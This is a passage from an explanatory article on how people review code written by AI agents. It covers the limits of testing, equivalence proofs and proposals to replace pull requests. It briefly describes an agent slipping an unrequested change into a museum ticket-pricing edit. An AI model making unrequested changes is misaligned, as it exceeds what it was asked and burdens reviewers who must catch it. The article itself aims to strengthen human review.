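Random inputs can miss rare cases too. If a fault affects a fraction q of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one input in 10,000, 2,000 random inputs would all miss it about 82% of the time. Real tools use better methods to choose inputs, but no list of tickets would expose the change to the printing loop, because whether the printer is working isn't an input to the loop.

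The comparison therefore has to include a simulated printer that fails at different moments. A tool could make each outside call fail in turn and compare the printed tickets, the log and the running time of the two versions, so nobody would have to think of the particular failure in advance. A run that finds no difference is evidence only about the behaviour it tested (*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, 2026).

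### Proving that two versions are equivalent

A proof can show that an edit preserves the code's behavior for every input. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (Britton, Pak and Potanin, 2026) presents REM2.0, a tool that moves a selected block of Rust code into its own function. It can then translate the old and new versions into mathematical form, generate a proof that they are equivalent, and have the proof checker Coq verify it.

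The extraction takes a few thousandths of a second. The proof takes far longer and works only for a subset of the language. Britton and colleagues tried it on 20 small benchmarks and obtained complete proofs for those within the subset. The method covers only one kind of refactoring and depends on the translation being faithful.

Proving that two versions of the code are equivalent is too limited a method for most pull requests today, but it could be worth the effort for code that handles payments or access. Even a perfect proof would show only that the new code does what the old code did, including any bugs. If the user has asked for new behaviour, the versions shouldn't be equivalent, which is another reason to keep the refactoring in its own commit.

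### Reviewing the prompt, the intent or the evidence

Several proposals from 2026 go further and raise the question of whether the diff should be the main thing people review. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) analysed 50 documents on the subject, such as company announcements, project policies and essays. Six of them proposed reviewing the instructions given to the agent, four instead of reviewing the code and two before reviewing it.

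The case for reviewing the prompt is that it is short and shows what the author wanted, which a diff doesn't. A mistake in the request is also easier to fix before the agent has written 1,000 lines. But the same prompt can produce different code each time. The museum's request for a higher full price was clear, and someone who approved only that prompt would have missed the unrequested change for sixteen-year-olds.

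Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that pull requests at Salesforce regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, while the time people spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. The company's review system keeps the diff but groups related changes by their apparent purpose, so that a reviewer can read the server code and screen code for a new feature together. This should help reviewers catch mistakes that span several files. But an AI system guesses the purpose of the changes, so it might put an unrequested edit in a group where it seems to belong. The company gives no figures on missed bugs.

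Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose that outside contributors submit evidence for a change instead of code to merge. An agent condenses the contributor's code, tests, failed attempts and corrections into a package, which the contributor confirms. If people in the project want the change, the project's own agent writes the code again under the project's rules. Reviewers then don't have to work out a stranger's intentions from a large patch. The process adds several steps, though, and Zhang and Sun accept that it is probably too heavy for small fixes. Their pilot simulated it on seven pull requests and doesn't show that it saves work. People would still review the new code before the merge, since the project's agent can also make mistakes.

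### Replacing pull requests or closing them

Of the 50 documents, 44 took a position on pull requests.

| Position | Documents |
|---|---|
| Keep them and add tools | 9 |
| Attach a new kind of record to them | 9 |
| Replace them with something else | 11 |
| Restrict who can submit them | 12 |
| Leave GitHub but keep pull requests | 2 |
| Do without pull requests and human review | 1 |

These numbers describe a debate more than common practice, because 22 of the 50 documents came from companies that sell related products.

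Only Zed reported using a replacement. In its tool Delta, people review a change inside the conversation with the agent that wrote it. They can ask the agent to explain or revise the code, and their comments stay attached to the code as it changes. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta itself this way. This lets a reviewer ask about a strange line with the record of how it came about at hand. But the agent's explanation may be wrong, and somebody still has to decide whether to merge the code. Zed still accepts pull requests for its main editor.

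Projects had most often responded by restricting contributions from outsiders. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers, and Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. These restrictions make it clear who is responsible for each change and leave maintainers with less to read. They also shut out newcomers who might have become maintainers, and they do nothing about mistakes by the maintainers' own agents.

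Willison (2026) describes an extreme case, a team at the security company StrongDM that builds software without anyone looking at the agents' code. If agents write more than people can read, a team with good automatic checks may do better to spend its time strengthening them than reading code in a hurry. But the company is still responsible if unread code charges a customer the wrong amount, and it has accepted the risk of every kind of mistake that its checks can't detect.

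Treude and Baltes found no test of whether any of these proposals improves review. They plan an experiment in which developers review agents' changes using the diff alone, or the diff plus either the prompt, a short explanation or the full session record. They will count the defects reviewers find and the false alarms. A useful fifth group would review a diff that omits every moved line a program has already matched with its original.
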